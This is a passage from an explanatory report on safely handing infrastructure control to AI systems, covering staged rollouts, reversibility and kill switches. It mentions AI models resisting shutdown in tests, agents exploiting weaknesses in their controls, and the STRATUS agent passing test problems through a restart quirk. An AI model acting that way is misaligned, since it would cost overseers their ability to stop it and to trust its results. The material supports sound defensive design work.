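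### Have the repairs worked?

After the October outages, Microsoft closed the route engineers had used to bypass the protection system. It also made servers finish processing new settings before reporting success, so that each stage can detect this kind of fault within ten seconds. It lengthened the rollout of customers' settings from 5–10 minutes to about 45, then shortened it to about 20 by March 2026. On every server, a separate program called Food Taster now loads new settings before the programs that handle customers' traffic do. When engineers fed it faulty settings in a January 2026 drill, it crashed as expected, and the system halted the update within about five seconds without affecting customers.

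Other companies announced similar fixes. CrowdStrike promised to send updates of this kind to a canary group first, and Cloudflare promised to put configuration changes through the same staged, monitored process as its software. Google said it would spread global data gradually and put new code behind feature flags, switches that let engineers turn on a function for a few customers at a time. Changes to these flags also need staging. On 19 May 2025, three weeks before Google's larger outage, a configuration change disabled a flag by mistake, and the resulting problems lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025).

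It is hard to tell how many outages these repairs have prevented. Microsoft's drill shows that Food Taster can stop a fault that engineers planted, but the next fault may be different. A quiet period afterwards would also prove little, because large outages are rare. A service that averages two serious outages a year has about a 22% chance of going nine months without one even if nobody repairs anything. Companies also tend to make big repairs after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably have been better anyway. Microsoft introduced several repairs at once and also slowed the rollout, so the record can't show which of these changes helped.

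The Azure outages of September 2026 do not settle the question either, because they involved different services from Azure Front Door. But they show that Microsoft had not removed the same weakness everywhere, because in both October 2025 and September 2026 a health check reported success too early and the rollout continued.

With more than 300 rollouts a day, a company like Microsoft could randomly give half of them a longer wait and compare how many smaller faults reached customers. A water utility makes too few large changes to run such an experiment, so it has to rely on evidence from elsewhere and on drills with planted faults.

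### When a fix is urgent

A slow rollout can do harm when the change fixes a security flaw that attackers could exploit. In early 2018, Microsoft had to protect millions of machines against Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. According to Li and colleagues, it set Gandalf, its system for monitoring rollouts, to catch as many faults as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, and had engineers follow the rollout closely. Microsoft could accept the false alarms because it had enough engineers to investigate them all.

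Operators can compare the expected cost of releasing a fix everywhere at once with that of using a canary first. Suppose a security fix has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, which would cost \$5 million if it reached every machine. Releasing the fix everywhere at once then has an expected cost of \$50,000. If a canary catches 80% of such flaws and limits the damage from those to \$250,000 each, the expected cost falls to \$12,000.

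If each day without the fix carries a 0.1% chance of a \$10 million attack, a day's delay costs \$10,000 on average. At that rate, the canary is worth a delay of just under four days. If attackers are already exploiting the weakness and the daily risk is 2%, the canary is worth a delay of only about four and a half hours. That still leaves time for a short canary, since Li and colleagues report that most catastrophic problems in Azure appear within an hour of a rollout. CrowdStrike's update gathered data on possible attack techniques, so an hour's delay would probably have done very little harm.

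Urgency can also lead engineers to skip the stages for a change that seems minor. By its own account, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a change on 5 December 2025 to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so engineers switched the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. This second change triggered an old bug and, for about 25 minutes, disrupted sites that accounted for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Operators with a fast route for emergencies should therefore reserve it for the fix itself and give any accompanying change at least a brief canary.

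## Can changes to physical plant be staged and undone?

When an update fails its canary test, a cloud company can usually reinstall the old version and carry on as before. A water utility can copy only part of this method, because its sites differ, pipes connect them, and a command's effects can remain after someone withdraws it.

### Different sites on one network

A canary works best when the first few machines resemble the rest, but in a water network even the pipes differ. Hydraulic engineers Pothof and Karney, in *Guidelines for transient analysis in water transmission and distribution systems*, put the speed of a pressure wave at about 1,250 metres per second in steel pipe and 400 in PVC. A sudden change in flow changes the pressure by

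$$\Delta p = \rho\,c\,\Delta v,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water, $c$ is the wave speed and $\Delta v$ is the change in the water's speed. Suddenly stopping water that moves at 1 metre per second therefore raises the pressure by 12.5 bar in steel but only 4 bar in PVC. A routine for closing valves could pass a trial in a zone with PVC pipes and then cause three times the surge in a zone with steel ones. For a new dosing rule, the imaginary utility has no second site at all, because it has only one treatment works.

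A local trial can also have distant effects. Pothof and Karney describe a network in which three pumping stations follow a demand forecast while a fourth adjusts its pumps to hold the pressure. If one of the forecast-driven stations loses power, the pressure drops, the other two slow down, and the fourth has to make up for all three. If every station had been holding the pressure, the three remaining stations would have shared the work. An AI system that took over the stations one at a time, and ran each to a forecast, could remove this shared backup without any trial looking abnormal, because the weakness would appear only when a station failed.

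Electricity grids connect much larger areas. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission system operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid disconnections of generators, and does not list AI among them. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), measures that grid operators had taken beforehand damped the oscillations but raised the voltage. Those measures would have passed a trial that measured only the oscillations. Once large groups of generators began to disconnect, the Spanish grid lost its AC lines to France and Morocco within about 24 seconds. Restoring an earlier voltage setting at that point would not have brought the generators back, because operators have to restart them and synchronise them with the grid.

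### The second surge

Suppose the utility's AI system closes a valve on a 2-kilometre iron main carrying water at 1 metre per second. A pressure wave travelling at 1,000 metres per second takes 4 seconds to reach the far end and return. If the flow stops in under 4 seconds, the pressure upstream of the valve jumps by about 10 bar, on top of the normal 4 bar. Downstream, the water keeps moving under its momentum and the pressure falls. If it falls below the pressure of the surrounding groundwater, dirty water can enter the main through small leaks.

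A valve that takes 15 seconds to close may still close too fast. Pothof and Karney note that the effective closure usually takes only 20–30% of the total closing time, which here is 3 to 4.5 seconds.

The AI system now detects the pressure alarm and rolls back the change by reopening the valve. The water accelerates again and sends a second wave into a pipe where the first is still travelling back and forth. According to West Virginia University's *Water hammer*, a sudden opening usually causes a smaller surge than a sudden closure, but the two waves can add together at some points in the network. The control screen then shows the valve open, as it was a minute earlier, even if a joint has cracked.

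Reversing a pump command has a similar problem. The US military manual *TM 5-813-9* describes how, after a pump stops, the water in the main keeps flowing forward at first, then flows back towards the station. Immediately reversing the stop command would restart the pump against the returning water.

The utility can reverse the valve safely if it does so slowly. Spreading the effective movement over five wave periods (20 seconds) would take 67 to 100 seconds of total valve travel. The executor should therefore apply the same speed limit to an undo as to the original command, even during an alarm.

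### From simulator to more sites

A failed trial can do lasting damage, so engineers introduce an AI system into a plant in steps. The system's errors do little harm in the early steps, and later steps expose more of the real equipment to it.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Bad decisions over thousands of imagined days, including bursts and power cuts | Anything the model of the plant leaves out |
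| Real control hardware connected to a simulator | Wrong units, late messages, commands that the PLC refuses | Sticking valves, leaks and wear |
| Shadow mode | Responses to real readings, including faulty ones | How the plant would have reacted |
| Advice | Whether operators find the proposals sensible, and what the accepted ones do | Effects of rejected proposals; control at machine speed |
| Control of one unit in a narrow envelope | Direct effects of the AI system's own commands | Behaviour near the limits; effects of several units together |
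| Wider envelope | Behaviour closer to the limits | Seasons and faults that have not yet occurred |
| More sites | Differences between sites, and some of their interactions | Rare combinations of faults |

Simulation is the only stage in which the utility can burst a main on purpose, but engineers have to think of the right burst to test. Pothof and Karney warn that the load a designer expects to be worst often isn't, and recommend software that searches for worse ones. They also regard a simulation model as an aid to decisions, not an exact predictor. A controller trained in a simulator can come to depend on the simulator's mistakes, so the utility should also test it on a differently built model.

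In the second stage, engineers connect a spare PLC to the simulator. The simulator calculates tank levels and sends them to the PLC as if they came from real gauges. If the AI system sends a pressure in bar to a PLC that expects metres of water, the mistake appears in this test, where it can't cause a flood.

Shadow mode uses real readings, but its results become harder to interpret each time the AI system disagrees with the operators. Suppose the AI system would have started a pump at 2 a.m. and the operators did not. By 3 a.m. the tank is lower than the AI system would have left it, so its next decision responds to a situation it would not have created. If the AI system agrees with the operators on 95% of hourly decisions, and the disagreements are independent, it has only a 29% chance of matching them for a whole day. The utility can still check the record for dangerous proposals, but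 it can't add up the electricity that a week of proposals would have saved.

### The ENEOS Materials trial

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, went through most of these stages. It makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and purifies it in a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had not managed to do both. The plant's owner (JSR, then ENEOS Materials from April 2022) worked with the control-system maker Yokogawa to have a controller trained by machine learning adjust the valves instead.

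According to Yokogawa (2022), the controller learned in a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design information. The engineers then tested it on past data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred, and on live data, with experienced operators judging its instructions. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators reviewed the controller's recommendations for six months and entered the accepted valve settings by hand. After that, it controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, operators could return to conventional control, and the companies had planned what to do if the AI system malfunctioned.

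Between 17 January and 21 February 2022, the controller ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or a substandard product. It then ran through a year in which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C, and the plant adopted it permanently. Yokogawa (2023) reports a 40% cut in steam compared with manual control, counting only the steam previously used to maintain the column's liquid level.

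Six months of advice did not fully prepare the operators, because they had entered the settings by hand, at human speed, and could not see what simultaneous control would look like. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff explain that one person cannot work both valves at the same time, while the controller can, and that it sometimes moved them in ways nobody had considered. During the 35 days, nervous operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the controller.

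Yokogawa's accounts also differ on whether the controller stayed the same. The 2023 announcement says the same model remained in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The later interviews say a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a shutdown. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the trial is weaker evidence that a model can keep working after the plant changes.

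A manager at ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems. By the rule of thumb used earlier, four trouble-free years are still consistent with up to 0.75 problems a year, or one every 16 months. All these results come from the plant's owner and its supplier, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article. Unlike DeepMind and Trane, the owner and supplier did not alternate days between AI and conventional control, so better instruments or other improvements could account for part of the saving. Even so, four years of stable operation on a real column is much stronger evidence than a simulation.

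Other plants have followed.

| Plant | Start | What the AI controls | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS refinery, Kawasaki | January 2023 | Butadiene extraction | Better economy and efficiency than manual operation |
| The same refinery | January 2024 | Crude oil distillation, using 13 valves | More stable and efficient than manual operation |
| Aramco gas plant, Fadhili | Announced October 2025 | Core process of a unit that removes acid gases | 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases); about 5% less power |

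Preferred Networks, the AI company that built the Kawasaki system with the refinery's owner, reported the results in *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) and *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). It gives no percentages for the crude oil unit. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as being in regular operation. Aramco introduced the system at Fadhili in three phases. The detailed evaluation was still under way when the company gave these figures, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025).

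All these AI systems run units inside process plants, where engineers can watch one column or one gas unit closely. That makes them a reasonable guide to the utility's treatment works but a poorer one to its twelve connected zones. The method is also slow. At Yokkaichi, it took 17 months to get from the start of the project to direct control of two valves.

### How an AI agent can undo its own work

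A software agent can undo a change by restoring a snapshot it took beforehand, or it can take a compensating action, which makes up for the harm without recreating the earlier state. If a water utility's AI system sets the chlorine dose too high, staff cannot restore the water from a snapshot, but they can dilute it or flush it out.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that repair faults in cloud software, using snapshots and a rule that a failed repair must not leave the system worse than before. Two agents find and diagnose the fault with read-only access. A third makes the repair, and a fourth undoes it if necessary.

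Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the system and gives it a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and lost computing capacity. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the final score is no higher than the initial score, STRATUS keeps the result. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, latest first. In one example from the paper, a repair raises the score from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and STRATUS keeps it. Another repair raises the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS reverses it and the score returns to 15.

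Chen and colleagues prove that severity between attempts never rises above its starting level if only one agent changes the system at a time and every undo restores the earlier state exactly. To meet the second condition, STRATUS refuses any action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This would have helped in cases like PocketOS, as long as the agent could not delete the backup too.

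The researchers tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on two sets of simulated cloud faults. It repaired 9 of the 13 faults in AIOpsLab, compared with 6 for the best competing agent. In ITBench, it repaired 50% of the 18 faults, compared with 9.2% for the competitor. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab faults repaired | Average time |
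|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 s |

Thirteen faults is a small sample, but the gap between three and nine is large, and all three versions used the same model. That gap supports the researchers' explanation that failed repairs leave a system harder to fix. The ITBench result is weaker evidence because, in eight problems, STRATUS exploited a quirk in the test that made the planted fault disappear when the agent restarted the affected program. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting. If those eight are among the nine ITBench problems that STRATUS solved, only one success did not depend on the quirk.

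The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. A severity of 30 lasting two minutes doesn't violate it if the undo brings severity back to 15. Cloud customers might see some errors in those two minutes, but a water main could burst. STRATUS made at least one retry in over 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and five or more in over 30%. Five failed valve plans, each followed by an undo, would send ten pressure changes through the town's pipes. The utility could let its AI system try plans in a simulator and send only the best one to the executor.

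Comparing the score before and after an action can also mislead. If a burst main is draining zone 7, the pressure may keep falling after the AI system opens a valve to help, and the rule would then undo a useful action. Because the score counts alerts, an agent that silenced an alarm would appear to have improved the system. A utility should base the score on physical readings and use a simulation to estimate what would have happened without the action.

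The proof depends on exact undo, which is easier to achieve in modern cloud software than in most other places. An engineer can declare that three copies of a program should be running, and the platform starts or stops copies until there are three. Physical equipment can take longer to reach the state an operator declares, since pumps may need all night to fill a tank. Chen and colleagues concede that even in the cloud, a perfect undo remains difficult when a change affects data inside an application or systems outside the cloud.

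*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a recovery agent limited to seven kinds of action, and a small fixed program checks each action before it runs. With seven actions instead of an open command line, engineers could work out an undo for each in advance. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) reports a pilot in which agents changed computer networks through different interfaces. A higher-level interface with transactions made the agents more reliable but did not change how often they harmed other customers' networks. The separation between those networks prevented such harm whichever interface the agents used. The pilot had only 4 to 20 runs per condition, so it could easily have missed a difference. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud research, finds that the evidence for such practices, including STRATUS's rollback, comes mainly from software repositories and test systems.

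### Reversible, compensable or final

Engineers can classify an action as reversible, compensable or final before they allow an AI system to take it. An action is reversible if a tested command can restore the physical condition, not just the setting, before any harm occurs and without taking the plant outside its operating envelope. It is compensable if no command can do that but another action can repair the harm at a cost the utility has agreed to bear, and final otherwise.

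| Action | Possible undo | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Start a pump | Stop it at the normal rate | Reversible until the tank overflows |
| Close a valve between zones slowly | Reopen it slowly | Reversible while both zones keep their pressure |
| Close the same valve in seconds | Repair the pipe and flush the main | Compensable, or final if dirty water reaches the taps |
| Disconnect a generator | Use reserve power until it restarts | Compensable if there is enough reserve |
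| Raise the chlorine dose too far | Dilute or flush the water | Compensable until people drink it, then final |
| Erase past readings | Restore a separate backup | Reversible if the backup is complete, otherwise final |

An action's class can change with time, so each entry needs a deadline. If treated water passes through a tank that holds 600 cubic metres, and the town draws 300 an hour, staff have about two hours to stop an overdose from leaving the works. If the alarm takes three hours to detect the overdose, the action is irreversible in practice. The utility could avoid this by holding each batch until a test confirms the dose, much as STRATUS moves a file instead of deleting it.

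A plan with several steps is only as reversible as its least reversible step. For the warm evening's plan, the executor should start the pumps and close the valve first, check the pressures, and raise the chlorine dose last. If the valve causes trouble, the executor can reverse the earlier steps before any extra chlorine has entered the water. Engineers should also test reversing each step during commissioning, at the highest flow the plant allows, because a valve that reopens smoothly at midnight may behave differently during the evening peak.

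## Does a kill switch leave the infrastructure safe?

A kill switch leaves the AI system's earlier changes in place, so the town's safety depends mostly on what happened before anyone pressed it and on what takes over afterwards.

### The steps of a stop

Suppose the imaginary water utility's AI system misreads a gauge one night and switches off the pumps that fill a tank. The table gives invented times for the operator's response.

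| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The operator sees that the tank is lower than usual | 10 min |
| Deciding | The operator checks a second gauge and blames the AI system | 5 min |
| Getting authority | A manager has to agree by phone | 15 min |
| Cutting | The operator blocks the AI system's network path | 1 min |
| Dealing with earlier commands | The operator finds and cancels two more pump stops waiting in a queue | 4 min |
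| Reaching a safe state | The old level rule takes over and the pumps start | 5 min |

After these 40 minutes, the utility still has to run on its fallback until engineers repair the AI system. A faster switch would save at most one minute, but letting the operator press it without phoning would save 15. In a blog post reprinted by New Business, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly advises organisations to settle who can stop an AI agent before they connect it to real systems, and to give those people the power and the incentive to intervene.

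An operator also needs to know how much suspicion justifies a stop. If stopping costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$, the operator should press the switch when the probability of a real fault exceeds $C/L$. With a good fallback, a stop might cost \$2,000 in extra electricity and staff time. If the fault would cost \$500,000, the operator should stop the system once the probability exceeds 0.4%. With a fallback so poor that each stop costs \$100,000, the threshold rises to 20%, so improving the fallback lets the operator justify stopping earlier.

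### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The clearest example of a system that was slow to stop is a conventional trading program. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US stockbroker Knight Capital sent unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what Knight's staff saw and did.

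Knight had installed new software in stages over the preceding days, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. When the market opened, that server ran old code that no longer kept track of how many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about \$3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about \$3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The company lost more than \$460 million, or about \$10 million for each minute of the fault.

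Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, before the losses began, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or send automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

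Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. While trying to fix it, they rolled back the new software on the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began running the old code that contained the fault as well. If the fallback can carry the load, a utility's operators should cut off the AI system first and look for the cause afterwards.

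An automatic stop could have acted much sooner. The account had a \$2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions had grown steadily, they would have passed \$2 million in under a second and \$100 million in about 41 seconds. At the average rate of loss, stopping when positions reached \$100 million would have kept the loss to about \$7 million. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of the firm, so it was capable of adding one here.

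After the orders stopped, Knight still had billions of dollars in positions to unwind, much as a utility would still have an empty tank after shutting off its AI system. A tank usually empties more slowly than a trading program loses money, but an AI system that can change many sites at once might leave just as little time to find the cause.

### Ways to cut off an AI system

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Ending the agent's process may not be enough. The NCSC also wants controls that can quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt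 its communication with the underlying model, which often runs on another company's computers.

| Method | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the process | One running copy of the agent | Other copies, programs the agent has started, commands it has already sent |
| Cut the link to the model | New plans | A program the agent wrote earlier |
| Revoke its credentials | New logins | Open sessions, and digital passes that devices accept until they expire |
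| Block its network path | New commands from outside the control network, whichever program sends them | Schedules stored in the PLCs, and any program already inside the control network |
| Disconnect the actuators | Powered movement of the equipment | Flows and momentum; the fallback can no longer move the equipment either |

Ending the process is the least dependable of these because many computing platforms automatically restart a program that stops. Revoking a credential can be slow. If the credential lasts an hour and a device checks only its expiry time, the agent could keep using it for up to an hour after the utility revokes it. A five-minute credential limits the delay to five minutes. The NCSC recommends the shortest workable lifetime. It also suggests that a separate program could add the credential to each request, so that the agent never holds it. An operator could then stop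 the agent by switching off that program's service to it.

The agent also needs its own identity, as the NCSC recommends. If the agent used the night operator's account, revoking that account would lock the operator out of the controls when the operator most needed them.

For the water utility, the best first step is to block the AI system's network path. The system sends all its proposals to the executor through one channel, so a single block stops them. That channel needs to be separate from the connection the operators' screens use, or the block would leave operators unable to see the water network they had just taken over. Once the path is blocked, engineers can revoke the AI system's credentials, save a copy of its records and then end its process.

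In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the kill switch must not depend on the AI system's cooperation. The NCSC also warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them. The block should therefore run on equipment that the AI system cannot log in to, and the system's credentials should not let it lift the block.

### Commands that outlive the AI's access

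If the AI system sends the PLCs a 24-hour pumping schedule at 6 p.m. and the operator cuts off the AI system at 9 p.m., the PLCs still have 21 hours of the schedule to follow. To prevent this, the executor can release the schedule in 15-minute pieces, each with an expiry time. When the last piece expires, each PLC goes back to its level rule. The operator can also cancel the remaining pieces before they expire.

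Many controllers keep their last setting when new instructions stop arriving. This is useful during a brief network fault but can become dangerous. If a tank has room for another 300 cubic metres and is filling at 150 cubic metres an hour, it will start to overflow after two hours if the pump stays on. The utility needs to choose how long each device may hold its last setting, and the device's own clock needs to enforce that limit.

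A stop can also interrupt a sequence. The AI system might have opened one supply to zone 7 but not yet closed another. Leaving both open may be harmless, but if the system closed one supply before opening the other, a stop between the two steps would leave the zone with no supply. Engineers should mark the points at which the executor can safely pause. If the stop comes anywhere else, the executor should finish the current step or slowly reverse it.

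### Why cutting the power may not be the safe stop

Machine designers have long had to decide whether to stop equipment abruptly or in a controlled way. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | What happens to the power | What this could mean for a large pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stop immediately removes power from the actuators | The motor loses power at full speed |
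| 1 | Power remains on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, and then goes off | The motor slows over a minute before losing power |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and power stays on | The motor slows to a halt and remains ready to move |

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency-stop functions, allows a category 0 or 1 emergency stop, depending on the risk. Category 0 suits a machine that halts almost at once without power, or one whose controls might be too faulty to manage a slower stop. But a heavy saw blade may spin for a minute after losing power, when its motor could have braked it in seconds. Abruptly cutting power to the utility's large pumps can send a pressure surge through the main, so a category 1 stop usually puts less strain on the pipes.

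These categories describe how to stop machinery, whereas the utility's kill switch should usually leave the machinery running under different control. An operator could still offer three similar ways to stop the AI system. The first cuts it off immediately, the second has the executor finish a tested sequence first, and the third removes the AI system's ability to act but lets it keep reading data and giving advice. The third preserves useful forecasts but is unsuitable if an attacker may have taken over the AI system or if its bad advice is the problem.

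ISO 13850 also requires that resetting an emergency stop not restart the machine by itself. A utility can apply the same rule to AI. Reconnecting the network path should leave the AI system in recommendation-only mode until a person separately restores its authority to make changes and discards the proposals it made before the stop. Otherwise the system could send a valve command based on conditions from three hours earlier.

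The safe state depends on the equipment. The utility's pumps should follow their level switches, and a valve between zones might hold its position until an operator has checked the pressure on both sides. The chlorine pump could return to the last dose a person approved, with the interlock still active. Setting the dose to zero would protect people from an overdose but expose them to untreated water.

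The safe fallback differs by sector. A train can usually be made safe by stopping it, although not in a burning tunnel. A telecom network may be able to keep using its last good routes for a while. An electricity grid can't be made safe by stopping it, because it has to balance supply and demand continuously.

### What happened when data centres left the grid

A sudden disconnection can affect a shared network, as a transmission line fault in Virginia showed in July 2024. About 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand disappeared at once. *Incident Review*, from NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of North America's grids, found that all of it came from data centres. The American Public Power Association said that customers had initiated the disconnections and that the grid's operators had not anticipated them.

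NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that losing so much demand raises both frequency and voltage. Frequency rises because generators briefly produce more power than customers use, and voltage rises quickly because less power is flowing through the lines. Planners had traditionally prepared for losing large generators but not for losing this much demand at once.

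Each data centre had a reason to disconnect. Power Magazine points out that switching to batteries costs a data centre nothing, while losing a rack of computers is expensive. But companies had copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites reacted together. NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) uses the phrase "3 strikes you're out" for the protection logic that takes a site off the grid after repeated disturbances. According to Power Magazine, NERC counted two more losses of over 1,000 MW in 2025. Construction Owners' *NERC Issues Rare Level 3 Alert Over Data Center Load Risks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level about the risks from data centres' changing demand.

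A badly designed kill switch could cause the same kind of sudden change as the Virginia event, although nobody there had pressed a kill switch on an AI system. Suppose an AI system manages 500 MW of battery charging on a grid that supplies 10,000 MW. If cutting off the system stops all the charging, the grid immediately loses 5% of its demand. With the same stored energy as in the earlier example of a lost generator, the frequency would initially rise by about 0.31 Hz per second.

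The operator can avoid this by removing the AI system's authority at once but changing the physical load gradually. Fixed software in the chargers could hold the current rate and then reduce it by 25 MW a minute, which would take 20 minutes and give generators time to adjust. At the water utility, the twelve zones could start their extra pumps two minutes apart, so the last would start 22 minutes after the first. A zone with a nearly empty tank would need to go first.

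### Six hours by hand, then almost a year

The fallback may also have to work when an attacker has damaged the normal controls. In December 2015, attackers entered the control systems of power companies in western Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at 30 substations, according to *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* by Dragos, an industrial security company. Dragos says 225,000 people lost power, while E&E News reports that nearly 250,000 homes and businesses did.

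The attackers also used a program called KillDisk to erase some of the software that operators needed to restart the system remotely. But the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era. Crews drove out and restored power by hand within six hours, according to E&E News. They could do this because the old controls did not depend on the erased software and people still knew how to use them.

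The emergency continued for the companies after power was restored. Dragos' *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* says they were without automation for almost a year. Dragos sells protection against such attacks and has a commercial reason to emphasise the damage, but a short outage is compatible with a long loss of automation, because crews can reconnect customers in an afternoon and still have months of manual work ahead. A utility that plans to operate manually until the system is back needs to know how long it could do so.

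Suppose the water utility has to keep one person at each of five pumping stations around the clock. That takes 840 hours a week. Eight qualified people working 60 hours each can provide only 480, enough for fewer than three stations. The utility would need 14 people working 60-hour weeks, or 21 working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for illness and holidays.

Local level switches can run the pumps much more cheaply, with staff visiting to check them. Manual operation is then a second fallback if the switches fail. The switches should work without the SCADA system, because the failure or attack that removes the AI system might also disable SCADA. The utility could save a little on maintenance by scrapping the switches once the AI system has run well for a few years, but its only fallback would then be manual operation, which it doesn't employ enough people to carry out.

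The fallback's settings also need maintenance. If a new housing estate has doubled a zone's evening demand since engineers last adjusted its level switch, the switch may start the pumps too late. The AI system will have adapted to the new demand, so nobody may notice the outdated setting until the fallback takes over. Whenever engineers change the network, they should check the fallback's settings as well as the AI system's.

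### Keeping manual skill

If the utility has ten operators and cuts off the AI system twice a year, each operator will take over once every five years on average. That is too little practice for work that may begin at 3 a.m. with several alarms sounding. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues did not measure how skill fades over years, so a utility cannot use it to decide how often its staff should practise.

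The utility could have every operator run the pumps without the AI system for one shift a month. If less efficient pumping costs \$200 per shift, the 120 shifts a year would cost \$24,000. The practice would pay for itself if it prevented one \$500,000 failure about every 20 years. It would also let staff discover obstacles such as a missing key to a valve chamber or a phone number that no longer works.

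Operators who train only in calm conditions learn the usual pump settings but not how to recover from a bad one. Some simulated shifts should therefore begin with a problem, such as a tank that is too low or a valve that is half closed. A new operator may need more of these sessions than someone who ran the network for years before the AI system was installed.

The utility also has to keep enough water in reserve for a person to take over. An AI system that adjusts pumps every minute might safely keep less in reserve than an operator who adjusts them every hour, but only while the AI system is running. If a low tank would empty before the operator could restore the supply, the utility needs to keep more water in it and accept a slightly higher electricity bill.

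### False alarms

An automatic switch reacts faster than a person, but it will sometimes stop the AI system when nothing is wrong. Suppose a monitor checks the system every hour and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time. It will cause almost nine needless stops a year. If the AI system has one dangerous fault every five years, only about one stop in 50 will be genuine, even if the monitor catches 90% of those faults. After dozens of needless stops, operators may be tempted to switch the monitor off.

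Requiring two independent signs of trouble would reduce the false alarms, but some faults would then escape.

| Rule | Needless stops a year | Dangerous faults caught | Net saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 8.76 | 90% | \$72,480 |
| Both of two independent signals | 0.009 | 81% | \$80,982 |

The table assumes that a needless stop costs \$2,000, a dangerous fault costs \$500,000, and the signals are equally reliable. Under these assumptions, two signals are slightly better than one. If a needless stop cost only \$200, one signal would be better, because the utility could tolerate more false alarms to catch more faults. The signals also have to be independent, so a pressure reading and a warning calculated from it count as one signal.

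The rule should differ for people. An operator who has good reason to suspect the AI system should not have to wait for a second signal before stopping it, and should not face criticism if the suspicion proves wrong. The utility can review needless stops to find out what misled the operator, but it should not judge performance by how many there are, because an operator who never makes a needless stop may be waiting too long.

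### Attackers who reach the switch

The attackers in Ukraine opened the breakers through the same systems that the operators used to open them. A remote kill switch creates a similar risk, because an attacker who gains access to it can use it to cause a disruption. The attacker could also disable the switch before tampering with the AI system, or restore the AI system's access after an operator has removed it.

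A good fallback limits the first danger. An attacker gains little by pressing a switch that only puts the pumps under their level rules, but can drain the town's tanks with a single command if the switch cuts power to every pump. This is another reason to separate the AI system's kill switch from the emergency stops on the machinery.

Any qualified operator on duty should be able to stop the AI system without a second approval, but two people should have to approve restoring it, since a delay in restoring it is usually less harmful than a delay in stopping it. The control room could use a physical switch that disconnects the AI system from the network. A remote attacker could not reverse that switch, though someone inside the building still could.

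At unstaffed stations, the expiry times on commands sent to the PLCs also protect against an attacker who blocks the operator's stop message, unless the attacker is also sending valid commands. If the attacker controls the executor, the PLC's own limits and the separate interlocks have to contain the damage until staff arrive.

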